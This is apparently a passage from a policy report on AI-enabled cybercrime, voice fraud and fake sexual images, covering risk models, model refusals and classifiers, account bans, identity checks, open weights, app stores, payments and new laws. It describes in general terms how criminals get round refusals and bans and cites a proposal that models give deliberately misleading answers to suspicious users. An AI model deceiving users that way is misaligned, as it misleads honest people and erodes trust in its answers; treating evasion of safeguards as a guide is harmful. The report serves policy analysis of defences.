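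Fabien thought it would be more accurate to describe an AI model to security experts and ask them directly how much damage to expect. The experts could then account for whatever reactions they thought important. SaferAI's team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who answer a broad question may be imagining different scenarios. Splitting the problem up also shows where the risk comes from. Fabien answered that experts who agree on the narrow questions but not on the total must disagree with the model that connects the two, and that the method hides this disagreement.

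Fabien's point is strong if the aim is one good forecast. But a single figure for total damage isn't much use for choosing a defence, because it doesn't show which step to block. SaferAI would like to use both methods and compare them, but has lacked the time and money. It also hasn't yet checked its model against real incidents, so nobody can say which method is more accurate.

SaferAI defends publishing such rough numbers by pointing to nuclear power. The first large study of reactor accidents to use probabilities, in 1975, drew heavy criticism, and the American regulator partly rejected it in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the disasters regulators worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, began with minor faults. SaferAI's companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), adds that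 a numerical prediction is much easier to disprove than a warning of "significant" uplift.

### Other estimates from 2026

SaferAI doesn't appear to have published revised figures for its nine scenarios, but other researchers have made comparable estimates. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published in July by the AI governance research group GovAI, comes closer to what Fabien suggested. GovAI asked experts about worms, malware that spreads by itself. The experts' median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, when they assumed that AI that could help build worms was widely available. GovAI warns that the sample was small and the evidence patchy.

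Anterola and colleagues used a formula much like SaferAI's to estimate the harm from all cybercrime. Their baseline of about $500 billion a year comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) and is far more than victims report to the FBI. GovAI's summary of that work, *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, divides the total into about $200 billion lost by individuals, another $200 billion lost by businesses, and $100 billion in extra spending on defence. The 90 per cent range for the total is $100 billion to $1 trillion.

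Anterola and colleagues estimated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which newer models have since overtaken, would add $67.9 billion a year in harm, about 14 per cent of the baseline. Low-skill crimes such as phishing and the use of common malware accounted for 73 per cent of the increase. If defenders' use of AI prevented three quarters of the added harm from these crimes, the total increase would fall to $30.7 billion.

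The 73 per cent isn't evidence that AI mainly empowers unskilled criminals, because Anterola and colleagues chose the inputs themselves, fitted them to add up to $500 billion, and say that the dominance of low-skill crime is a modelling choice. The total also rises and falls with the baseline. Even if every other assumption were right, the $67.9 billion could be anywhere from about $14 billion to $136 billion across the baseline's 90 per cent range.

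None of these studies estimates the harm from cloned voices or fake sexual images. The closest to fraud are SaferAI's phishing scenario and a similar case study in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). The case study models AI-assisted phishing as a network of linked probabilities.

The formula could still help with both. In fraud, a perfect voice clone mainly improves one step, whether the victim believes the caller. If victims already believe half of human impostors, cloning can at most double the success rate. With fake nudes, users of a good app already succeed almost every time, so better models can hardly raise that rate. More harm would have to come mostly from more users and more images, as it did with Grok. The formula's last factor fits fake nudes badly, though, because dollars are a poor measure of the harm they do.

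Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, but leave it out because people could still get round the safeguards of even leading models. Anterola and colleagues do include access. On their central assumptions, keeping the extra harm below $1 billion a year would require safeguards that reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what an ordinary public release gives them. They don't claim that any existing safeguards achieve this.

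## Safeguards in the model: refusals, restricted access and open weights

A safeguard that falls far short of that target can still stop many people if most of them aren't very skilled or determined. Researchers disagree about whether the controls on today's models stop such people, partly because each control works on a different group.

### Refusals and filters

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. Many also run classifiers, separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block any that look dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes using both for GPT-6 Astra, the first model the company rated "Critical" for hacking ability. A classifier can also reroute a query instead of blocking it. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*, Claude Fable 5 passes queries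 on topics such as cybersecurity and biology to a less capable model, so people with innocent questions still get an answer.

In a test made up of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who tries once therefore succeeds 8.5 per cent of the time instead of 41 per cent. If every attempt had the same chance, regardless of the earlier ones, the chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts would be:

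GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 − 0.59¹⁰ ≈ 99.5%

GPT-6 Astra: 1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

So the newer model is a much bigger obstacle to someone who tries once or twice than to someone who keeps trying. But real attempts aren't independent. A novice who repeats nearly the same request will probably be refused again, while a skilled person may learn from each refusal. OpenAI can also respond to persistence, because it has Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

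### Monitoring and bans

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that detecting misuse after the fact is a far easier technical problem than building safety into the model. Their reason is that a model has to decide whether to refuse within seconds, often from a single request, while an investigator who reviews the account later may have hundreds of requests to read and sometimes an actual attack to compare them with. They add that the risk of losing an account or being prosecuted may deter some people.

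Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Users of 560 accounts had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and users of 54 had used it to move around inside a network they had broken into. Automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts, and Anthropic used what it learned to update its classifiers. These users had got some use out of Claude before they were banned, so refusals hadn't stopped all of them. The analysis can't show how many others the company missed.

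It also suggests that monitors can no longer identify dangerous users by how many attack techniques they use. The least skilled people in the sample used about 16 distinct techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. Anthropic found that a better warning sign was whether someone had set up the model to carry out several stages of an attack with little human input.

Bans are less useful against people who can replace an account. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in chatbot accounts on criminal forums, and requests for help evading bans. Criminals can also use someone else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes intruders who stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

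No single company sees everything a criminal does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the same people may use different AI models at different points in an operation. Losing an account may also not be very serious for an established gang. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes bans on fraud networks that were probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria and had used ChatGPT for scam scripts, impersonation and translation. The bans took away a convenient tool, but people can do all of that work without AI.

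### Identity checks and staged release

Someone testing a bank's security with its permission may need exactly the same help as someone robbing it. Since the request alone doesn't settle which of them is asking, AI companies have begun to check who the customer is. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, relaxes the safeguards for approved customers at three levels:

| Level | Main purpose | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
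|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Defensive work, such as analysing malware | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals have to provide a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic generally keeps data on members' activity to look for misuse, and it bans some activities, including extortion, at every level. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest level.

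OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. Individuals need a paid plan and a physical security key, and Biometric Update reports that they must also pass a government ID check. Even then, they can't get reduced refusals on the strongest models. OpenAI offers reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra only to businesses and other organisations with its higher level of approval.

These checks are probably the hardest control for a novice to get past. A teenager with no employer and no record of security work can't qualify for the higher levels, and most novices lack the skills or contacts to steal access from someone who qualifies. An experienced gang that already steals login details has a better chance.

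Companies also use restricted access to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available to a small group of organisations that secure important software. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the aim was to let them fix flaws before models with similar abilities became generally available or reached criminals. OpenAI did much the same with Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

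Some evidence suggests that criminals have not gained access to the strongest models. The misuse cases that Anthropic reported from December 2025 to August 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's output), involved its stronger Fable or Mythos-class models. But nobody outside Anthropic had Mythos for the first few months of that period, few people could use it after that, and Anthropic could report only the misuse it detected.

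### Why the evidence seems to conflict

Refusals slowed some participants in RAND's trial of AI advice. Aguirre and colleagues report that half of the participants with AI met refusals, and that 40 per cent of those who did needed three or more follow-ups. Those needing three or more made up one in five of everyone with AI, or about 16 people.

Zhang and colleagues are more pessimistic, inferring from their biology study that current safeguards hardly reduce misuse. In the study, 89.6 per cent of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming safeguards. The inference goes further than the evidence, because the researchers had a language model look for signs of difficulty in what participants wrote, rather than asking everyone to rate it. Anyone who never met a refusal, or didn't mention one, therefore counts as having had no difficulty. Some participants also had experience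 of writing prompts or testing language models, which a typical novice wouldn't have.

In logs from suspected criminals' computers, Biasini found that safeguards did little even when they were triggered. One person gave up on a model that refused and finished the job with an unrestricted one. Another model objected to helping someone who ran denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic that knock websites offline), but only after the person's tools were finished.

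By contrast, Hughes and colleagues see compelling evidence that safeguards hinder beginners. From late 2024, forum members complained that workarounds had become hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. By 2026, the workarounds they shared had become much more elaborate.

Part of the explanation is that logs overrepresent people who get the model to cooperate, while forums overrepresent people who are stuck, because they ask for help there. Someone who gives up at the first refusal leaves almost nothing in a log, but someone the model helps may leave weeks of work.

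The two studies also judge safeguards by different standards. Biasini looked at whether people got what they asked for. Hughes and colleagues care more about whether criminals can misuse a model at scale for long enough to build a business on it, and they argue that safeguards help prevent this even when they are fairly easy to get round. Someone who needs a single answer has to get past the safeguard only once, while someone selling a service based on the model has to do it again every time the company fixes something, with customers waiting. Safeguards that are weak against individual requests could therefore still make a criminal service expensive to run.

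### Delay, discouragement and prevention

A safeguard delays someone who gets the same result later, discourages someone who could have got past it but gives up, and stops someone who can't get past it. Studies that treat these effects as the same can badly misjudge how well the safeguard works.

Suppose a model refuses requests from 1,000 novices (the numbers are invented). The refusal delays 250 of them by an hour, 700 give up, and 50 are unable to get past it. In ordinary life, the refusal stops 750 of the 1,000 from using the model for this purpose. But if researchers paid the same people to keep trying for a whole day, most of the 700 would probably get through, and the safeguard could appear to stop only about 5 per cent of novices. The RAND and biology results may understate the effect of safeguards for the same reason.

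Some of the 750 may also switch to another tool. If 600 find one that works, the safeguard has stopped only 150 people from doing harm. A company can't measure this by counting its own refusals or bans.

A small obstacle should matter most to novices because they have fewer ways around it. An experienced programmer mainly wants help with ordinary code, which no model refuses, and can write the rest by hand, whereas a novice needs the model for everything. A novice may also be unable to tell whether a vague answer is a disguised refusal, a mistake or the best the model can do. Many novices are only mildly interested, so half an hour of frustration may make them give up.

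This argument fails when someone else has already got round the safeguards. A person who opens a nudify app never sees a refusal, because the builder has chosen or altered the model to avoid refusals. Hughes and colleagues quote a 2023 forum advert offering fake nudes for $1 each, and take such services as a sign that safeguards kept people from making the images themselves. That's plausible, but safeguards won't discourage many customers if getting round them costs only a dollar.

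Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter people better than refusals. Users who get a refusal know they have hit a safeguard and should look for another route, while a misleading answer can waste days of their time. Novices would be the easiest to fool, since they can't check the answer. But the model would also mislead some students, nurses and security staff whose questions looked suspicious, and once people knew about this, they would have good reason to distrust its other answers.

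### The case for acting at the model

Only a few companies train the most capable models, while almost anyone with a computer, a phone or a photograph online could be a victim. When one of those companies improves a safeguard on its own service, the change reaches every user at once, and schools and hospitals don't have to install anything. X's restrictions on Grok's account greatly reduced the number of images the account produced, although the abuse continued.

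Acting early matters most when the damage is hard to undo, as it is once other people have seen a fake nude. A safeguard in the model also requires nothing from victims, who may not know they are targets.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, argues that some protections make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where people use it, so a blanket rule for or against model-level protections isn't much help.

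### The same request can be innocent or harmful

That essay was a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that whether an AI output is safe usually depends on facts the model doesn't have. Their best example is a phishing email. The text might mention a close deadline and include a request to open an attachment, as thousands of honest emails do. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model isn't given, so it could refuse every phishing email only by refusing to write emails at all. They compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

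Even if a company fixed every known way round its model's refusals, the model would still write the phishing email, because nothing in the request breaks the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, to be placed where attackers use the output.

They do allow exceptions. They think it's important that models refuse to make sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They first listed nonconsensual sexual images as another exception, then withdrew it after a reader objected that a model can't know whether the person in the picture consented. A developer can still have the model refuse all nudes, and they consider this a worthwhile tradeoff because honest users lose fairly little, whereas refusing to write any emails would be absurd.

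For hacking, the cost of mistakes is much higher. Imagine that a company gets a million security questions, of which 1,000 come from criminals, and that its filter blocks 95 per cent of the criminal questions and only 1 per cent of the others. It would block:

0.95 × 1,000 = 950 criminal questions

0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990 legitimate questions

Even this unrealistically good filter blocks more than ten honest users for every criminal. OpenAI accepts that Astra's safeguards will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security.

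Models and their safeguards can now use more context than when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in March 2024. An agent that carries out an attack over many steps has far more information than a chatbot that writes one email, including information about the network it is attacking and what it does with the stolen files. OpenAI has also improved its safeguards' ability to consider several conversations together. This context makes some crimes much easier to recognise, although a criminal can still describe a real attack as an authorised test. Identity checks help with that problem by supplying information from outside the model. The companies therefore implicitly accept part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because their own programmes rely on knowing who the user is as well as on what the model does.

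### What open weights change

Most of these controls depend on users reaching the model through a company, so monitoring, bans and identity checks don't work on a downloaded model. A downloaded model keeps its refusals only until somebody trains them away, and after that anyone can copy the altered version.

The developer also can't recall a release. If researchers discover a year later that a model is more dangerous than anyone thought, the developer can publish a safer version but can't make people switch to it. Hughes and colleagues describe downloaded models as "frozen in time". The models don't improve, and a way round their safeguards keeps working, whereas on a company's service the same method might work for only a week.

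Developers can build a safeguard into the weights by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The model then has nothing for a user to unlock, and anyone who wants the missing ability has to find the material and train the model on it. This could work well for rare, specialised knowledge, such as the details of dangerous viruses. It is much less suited to the three harms in question. Malware uses the same programming languages as other software, and a fraudulent phone call uses ordinary speech. A developer can remove sexual pictures from an image model's training data, but one hobbyist with a small collection of pictures can train an add-on that restores the ability and share it with people who lack the skill to make one.

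Keeping the weights of the most capable models private often only delays open access to similar capabilities, recently by about four months for general ability. That delay can give a software company time to fix a flaw, but it does little to prevent fake nudes.

Open models also protect people, sometimes when closed models fail to. Forlini reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026) that Hugging Face said it had to use an open model against the July 2026 break-in because Anthropic's models refused to help. Anthropic's lowest level of verified access now covers this sort of emergency work, but approval takes about two days, a long wait for a company that applies only after an attack begins.

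Running a model locally also keeps sensitive data under the user's control, which is why Hughes and colleagues sorted their archive of criminal forum posts on their own machines. A user who has downloaded a model doesn't lose it when a company raises its prices, changes its rules or wrongly bans an account. A ban on open weights would take these benefits from legitimate users, while criminals would keep the copies they already have. The case for restricting a model's release is therefore much stronger when the model has an ability that no existing open model has.

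### Which harms these controls fit

Model-level controls are least suited to preventing fraud. The words of a scam call are often ordinary, the model has no information about who will hear them, and human impostors already steal large sums without AI. Voice-cloning companies can check that speakers have consented to having their voices cloned, which would stop some casual misuse, but a gang that fails the check can still have an actor read a script.

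Fake sexual images are the easiest harmful output for a company to refuse, because it can block all nudes without upsetting many customers. Refusals are therefore well worth having on popular chatbots, where they stop people who would never have looked for a nudify app. They do almost nothing to stop the apps themselves, which can run on open-weight image models that nobody can withdraw after release.

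Restricted access and monitoring are best suited to stopping advanced hacking, because attackers gain a lot from the newest models and only a few companies have them. Those companies can vet people who want access, monitor an agent throughout a long job, and give defenders a few months to fix the vulnerabilities it finds. These controls will stop far fewer people who only want simple malware to use on a poorly protected computer, because they don't need the newest model.

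## Safeguards outside the model: app stores, hosts, payments, law and likely targets

The developer of an open-weight image model can't shut down a nudify app built on it. But the app's owner still needs a web address, a host, a way to take payments and a way for customers to find the site, and mostly gets these from ordinary companies that could refuse. Kolina Koltai of the investigative news site Bellingcat told Brangham and Lane, in *Authorities struggle to stop AI tools generating nude images without consent*, that more "friction" in finding, paying for and profiting from these tools would reduce the problem. Others argue that users and owners would move elsewhere.

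### Where a nudify app depends on ordinary companies

Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, used more than a hundred sources to map the technologies behind AI-made intimate imagery. They sort 11 kinds of technology into five roles:

| Role | Technologies | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training data, AI models, and the apps and websites that make a model easy to use | Model developers, app makers |
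| Distribution | Social networks, messaging services, dedicated websites | The platforms |
| Discovery | Online communities, search engines, advertising, app stores | Companies such as Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple |
| Infrastructure | Sites that host code and models, web hosting, domain names, sign-in services | Companies such as Hugging Face, Cloudflare and Amazon |
| Monetisation | Payment processors | Card networks, PayPal, cryptocurrency firms |

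Many nudify sites use the same suppliers. ISD examined 181 sites in March 2026 and found that about 58 per cent used Cloudflare, a company that speeds up websites and protects them from attack. Many sites also seemed to have the same owners, which would mean there are fewer businesses to deal with than sites. ISD stresses that the suppliers may not know what these customers do.

Losing a supplier can shut down even a large site. MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025 after an unnamed provider cut it off and the site lost data. But ISD warns that modern web software lets owners switch providers quickly, so suppliers would probably have to act together.

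A ban by one company may reduce access to harmful models even if users copy some of them elsewhere. Civitai, which hosted most of the add-on models for faking specific people, banned models of real people in the spring of 2025. According to Ding and colleagues, users then copied more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. Civitai had held more than 34,000 models tagged "Celebrity" a few months earlier. If most of those were removed, only about one in seven reappeared on the obvious alternative. Others may be on less visible sites or on people's own computers, where they're at least harder for a newcomer to find.

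### What the app stores let through

App stores have had some success against apps that advertise what they do. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, reported 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in photographs. Both companies removed most of them. ISD still found plenty of nudify apps in March by searching for common terms, but it found none with the same searches in June.

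This doesn't help much if an app with a harmless description can do the same job. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) found 420 face-swap apps, which people mostly use for jokes, in the two stores and could test 155. Most of the others lacked the necessary feature, didn't work or were no longer in the store.

In each app, a researcher tried to put a clothed person's face on a nude body. The team used four pairs of pictures, covering men and women with lighter and darker skin. All the pictures were AI-generated, so that the test didn't create a fake of anyone real. An app counted as unsafe if it accepted all four pairs and safe if it refused them all.

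The team rated 109 of the 155 apps (70 per cent) unsafe, 16 partly safe and 30 safe. Eight of the partly safe apps failed only on people with darker skin. On Apple's store, 80 per cent of the apps were unsafe, compared with 59 per cent on Google's.

Google requires apps that offer generative AI to block prohibited content, while Apple has no such specific rule. The gap between the two stores is unlikely to be due to chance, and Daffalla and colleagues suggest that this difference in rules may explain it. That is plausible, but the stores also carry different apps from different developers. Any effect of Google's rule is limited, since most of the apps it covers had no effective filter.

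A store would have to test the apps itself to find the unsafe ones, as the researchers did. None of the descriptions mentioned nudity, and neither an app's popularity nor its terms of service predicted whether it had a filter. Some apps accepted explicit pictures even though they warned users not to upload them.

Filters don't seem to cost much. Among apps that charged for face swaps, the average price was $5.30 for safe apps and $5.47 for unsafe ones, though only nine safe apps charged. Most of the apps that disclosed in their privacy policies where they processed faces used remote servers, where a developer can add a filter without relying on the user's phone. Eric Zeng, one of the researchers, told Indicator that neither the developers nor the stores were taking the necessary precautions.

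The audit measured missing safeguards, so it can't show how many people use these apps for abuse. It does show that removing apps by name leaves a gap, because someone who searches for a nudify app and finds nothing can still get a similar result from a face-swap app in the same store. Requiring every image-editing app to block nudity would cover both kinds of app, but it would also keep adults from using them to edit nude pictures of themselves.

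### How people reach the websites

Websites don't need an app store. ISD estimated that the 181 sites drew more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. Somebody who used three of the sites probably counts three times, so the number of people is smaller. For the ten busiest sites, ISD also estimated where visits came from over three months:

| Source | Visits | Share |
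|---|---|---|
| Direct, such as typing the address or using a bookmark | 84.5 million | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% |
| Display advertising | 4.4 million | 2.7% |

These figures come from a commercial service that models web traffic, so they are approximate. At first sight they suggest that rules for search engines could affect at most a quarter of visits, and that rules for advertising would affect very few.

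But the table counts visits, and such rules could prevent only a person's first visit. If someone finds a site through a search engine or an advert, bookmarks it and comes back nine times, nine of the ten visits are direct, but without the search engine or advert there might have been none. Removing a site from search results would therefore have little effect on its regular users, and would work slowly by reducing the number of new ones.

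Search engines could do more. ISD found links to nudify apps on the first page of results from Google, Bing and Yahoo, often in articles ranking the "best" ones. When it asked six AI chatbots for a list of such apps, all six refused. Google and Microsoft each run one of those chatbots, so both companies already refuse these requests in their chatbots while their search engines still return the links.

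Advertising rules often fail. Meta bans adverts for nudify apps, but ISD found more than 600 identical ones aimed at British users of Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025. On X, 3,674 accounts posted links to one tool more than 7,000 times.

### Cutting off the money

Koltai argues that many owners are only in the business for the money and would try something else if it stopped paying. That's plausible for the large commercial sites. One that ISD studied claimed to have paid more than $2.6 million in referral commissions.

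In 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to the main payment firms asking them to refuse these sellers. But the card networks may have less control over these sites than the logos on the payment pages suggest. ISD looked closely at 28 of the sites and found that some payments that looked like ordinary card purchases went through cryptocurrency firms. At least four sites also took Telegram Stars, a currency that people can buy through Apple's and Google's stores, which gives Apple and Google some control that they don't appear to use.

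Payment controls also do nothing about people who aren't selling. The volunteers who make fakes on 4chan mostly want approval from other users, and many run free models on their own computers. Cutting off payments might still be worthwhile, because it could close most of the commercial sites, and a teenager is much more likely to use a website than to learn how to run a model.

### Did activity move when MrDeepFakes closed?

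The most careful study of displacement is *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025). It covers two events. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. On 5 May MrDeepFakes shut down. The study treats these events as one shock and measures what happened on 4chan and two other websites, which it calls A and B.

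Comparing activity before and after would have been misleading, because a site can grow for all sorts of reasons. They therefore built what statisticians call a synthetic control. For each section of a site that carried fakes, they took the pornographic sections that didn't focus on fakes and found the weighted average of them that had best matched it before 28 April. They then assumed that this average showed what would have happened without the two events:

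effect in a given week = actual posts − (w₁ × posts in section 1 + w₂ × posts in section 2 + …)

The weights w₁, w₂ and so on can't be negative and add up to 1.

To see whether chance could explain a gap, the researchers repeated the calculation for each comparison section, as if the events had targeted it. They treated the result as significant if the fakes section departed from its prediction more than all the others did. With 27 sections, the probability of ranking first by chance is 1 in 27, or 3.7 per cent. 4chan had only ten usable sections, so the probability there could not fall below 10 per cent, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold.

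| Site and section | What they counted | Average weekly difference | Chance of so high a rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 10% |
| Website A, fakes | Posts | +737 | 3.7% |
| Website A, fakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 3.7% |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 2.0% |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1.8% |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 53.5% |
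| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 16.7% |

Activity rose clearly on Website A and in one section of Website B, and probably on 4chan. The table shows no significant falls. The 4chan board covers more than AI fakes, but 86 per cent of the 1,000 thread-starting posts that the researchers read were requests for fake sexual images.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events mostly moved activity from one place to another. There is good evidence that activity didn't fall on these sites. Timing is one reason the evidence that it moved there from somewhere else is weaker. Posts on Website A began to exceed the prediction in mid-March, weeks before either event and around the time of a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, so its figures just before the House vote are unusual.

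MrDeepFakes collected 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 134 a week. Website A's increase alone was more than five times that. Former MrDeepFakes users therefore also seem unlikely to account for all of the growth, even though MrDeepFakes was probably busier than average towards the end and a post on one site isn't quite the same as a post on another.

This method can't rule out better AI tools as another possible cause. A new image model makes fakes easier to produce, but it doesn't give people more holiday photographs or film stills to post in the comparison sections. If tools improved during 2025, the fakes sections would have outgrown the others even if Congress hadn't acted and MrDeepFakes had stayed open.

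The study also ended in September 2025, before the new Act required online platforms to remove anything. It therefore tests the effects of the threat of prosecution and the loss of one site, but not of compulsory removal. It counted people who post but not the larger number who only look, and these viewers may be less willing to find another site.

Grok is a rough comparison, since X restricted a feature without closing anything. ISD counted more than 428,000 posts on X between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most came before 11 January. There were about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, by which time Grok seemed to have stopped complying. Some people had presumably switched to Grok's separate app or to a nudify site, and others may have lost interest once the story left the news. Nobody tracked them, but it's hard to believe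 that all of them took the trouble to switch.

### The law in late 2026

Since 19 May 2026, the removal duty has required platforms in the United States to remove a reported intimate image and any known identical copies within 48 hours. *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026), from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the duty, gives a maximum penalty of $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counts as one violation, a platform that ignored 1,000 of them could owe about $53 million.

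This gives large companies a strong reason to comply, but it may not affect the sites in the displacement study much. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro point out that posts on 4chan disappear within days, often before anybody could process a removal request. Website A offers no way to ask for removal, and its technical records point to Belize. The duty also starts only when a victim finds the image and reports it. If the platform does nothing, the FTC asks the victim to file a second complaint, with the government (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

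The Act does less about the tools. It covers places where people share images, and Daffalla and colleagues think it probably doesn't apply to app stores or to a face-swap app that only returns the picture to the user. The FTC seems willing to use it against some nudify sites. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reports that the agency wrote to a dozen of them in May, though the FTC stated in the letter that it had not formally found that they had broken the law. By June, Koltai believed that prosecutors had charged three people under the Act's criminal provisions.

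American states have also mostly targeted individuals. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and found only five that explicitly dealt with technology companies. Small differences in wording can change which tools a law covers. Tennessee's law covers tools *designed* to make this material, so it would probably miss a face-swap app sold as a joke. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the maker of a tool that somebody has *used* this way, if the maker had no reasonable safeguards. That could cover many of the apps in the audit.

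Minnesota went further and banned the technology itself, with penalties of $500,000 per violation from 1 August 2026. Grok's maker, xAI, sued, arguing that the ban violates the constitutional right to free speech. Masnick (2026), a technology writer with no sympathy for nudify apps, agreed that the law was far too broad. In September a federal judge let the state enforce the ban while the case continued (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). The judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. An appeals court then temporarily blocked the ban (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2 October 2026). Neither decision settles whether a state may ban such tools.

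Britain has fewer constitutional obstacles. Making an intimate fake of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to make one, has been a crime there since 6 February 2026. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, also makes it a crime to supply nudification tools and sets a 48-hour deadline for removing images that people report. ISD doesn't say when the ban on tools takes effect, and considers it too early to judge the Act. It also points out a gap in the Online Safety Act, which doesn't place the same duties on app stores as on social networks and search engines.

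Passing a law does not ensure that sites will follow it. An older British rule has required sites that show pornography to check users' ages properly since July 2025. ISD found that two of the 163 nudify sites it could reach from Britain in April 2026 did so.

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires large app stores to assess and reduce the risks they create. In May 2026, Daffalla and colleagues described a provisional ban under the EU's AI Act that would cover both nudify apps and general image apps without safeguards. It is the broadest of these rules and would have covered most of the apps they tested. The wording wasn't final then, and a ban would face the same problem as the American laws, because many of the developers are abroad. Of the 70 Android apps in the audit, only three came from developers in the United States, and the ten most common countries included just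 one EU member, Italy, with two apps. A regulator will usually find it easier to make Apple or Google remove an app than to fine a small company on another continent.

### Stopping a fraud after the voice is convincing

Outside the model, the company that sells the voice-cloning service has the first chance to prevent voice fraud. It can require the person whose voice is being cloned to read a randomly chosen sentence aloud, which is hard to fake with only an old recording. A check like this might have stopped the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. Most of the companies Consumer Reports tested asked for much less. Even good checks would mainly stop amateurs.

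American phone companies have to attach a digital signature to many calls to vouch for the number displayed. This makes it harder to call under somebody else's number. The signature doesn't establish who is speaking, and a criminal with a properly registered number passes the check. The system also depends on phone companies being honest and careful. The company that put the New Hampshire calls onto the network gave them the highest level of assurance, although the calls displayed the number of someone who had nothing to do with them.

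Banks are in a better position, because almost every fraud needs a payment and the bank doesn't have to judge whether the voice is real. Since late 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before. A delay is often enough to make these frauds fail. Both the British energy firm's executive and Gary Schildhorn soon had reason to doubt the caller, and a hold on the firm's first payment might well have saved the €220,000.

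Delays annoy honest customers, some of whom will leave a bank that stops too many payments. British banks have a reason to accept that risk. Since October 2024, they have generally had to refund individuals whom criminals trick into making a bank transfer within the country, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so the receiving bank also has a reason to investigate the criminal's account or refuse to open it.

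Refunds help victims but don't take the money back from criminals, so they reduce fraud only if banks respond by blocking more payments and closing more accounts. Customers may also be less careful if they expect to get their money back. The rule doesn't protect large companies or cover transfers abroad, the cases where cloning seems to help most, so neither Arup nor the energy firm would have got a refund.

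Criminals can switch to cryptocurrency, gift cards or cash, but each is slower or looks stranger to the victim than a bank transfer. Regulators are also starting to consider the companies that connect scammers with victims. Newsroom America (2026) reports that the FTC asked in September whether it should change its impersonation rule, or take other action, to address advertising systems that help such scams spread.

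### Patching and detection

Malware is unusual among harmful applications because the maker of the software it attacks can often fix the weakness it exploits. One fix from a browser company can protect hundreds of millions of people, regardless of who wrote the malware or which model they used. Attackers can't get around the fix by moving to another host, as they can when a website is banned.

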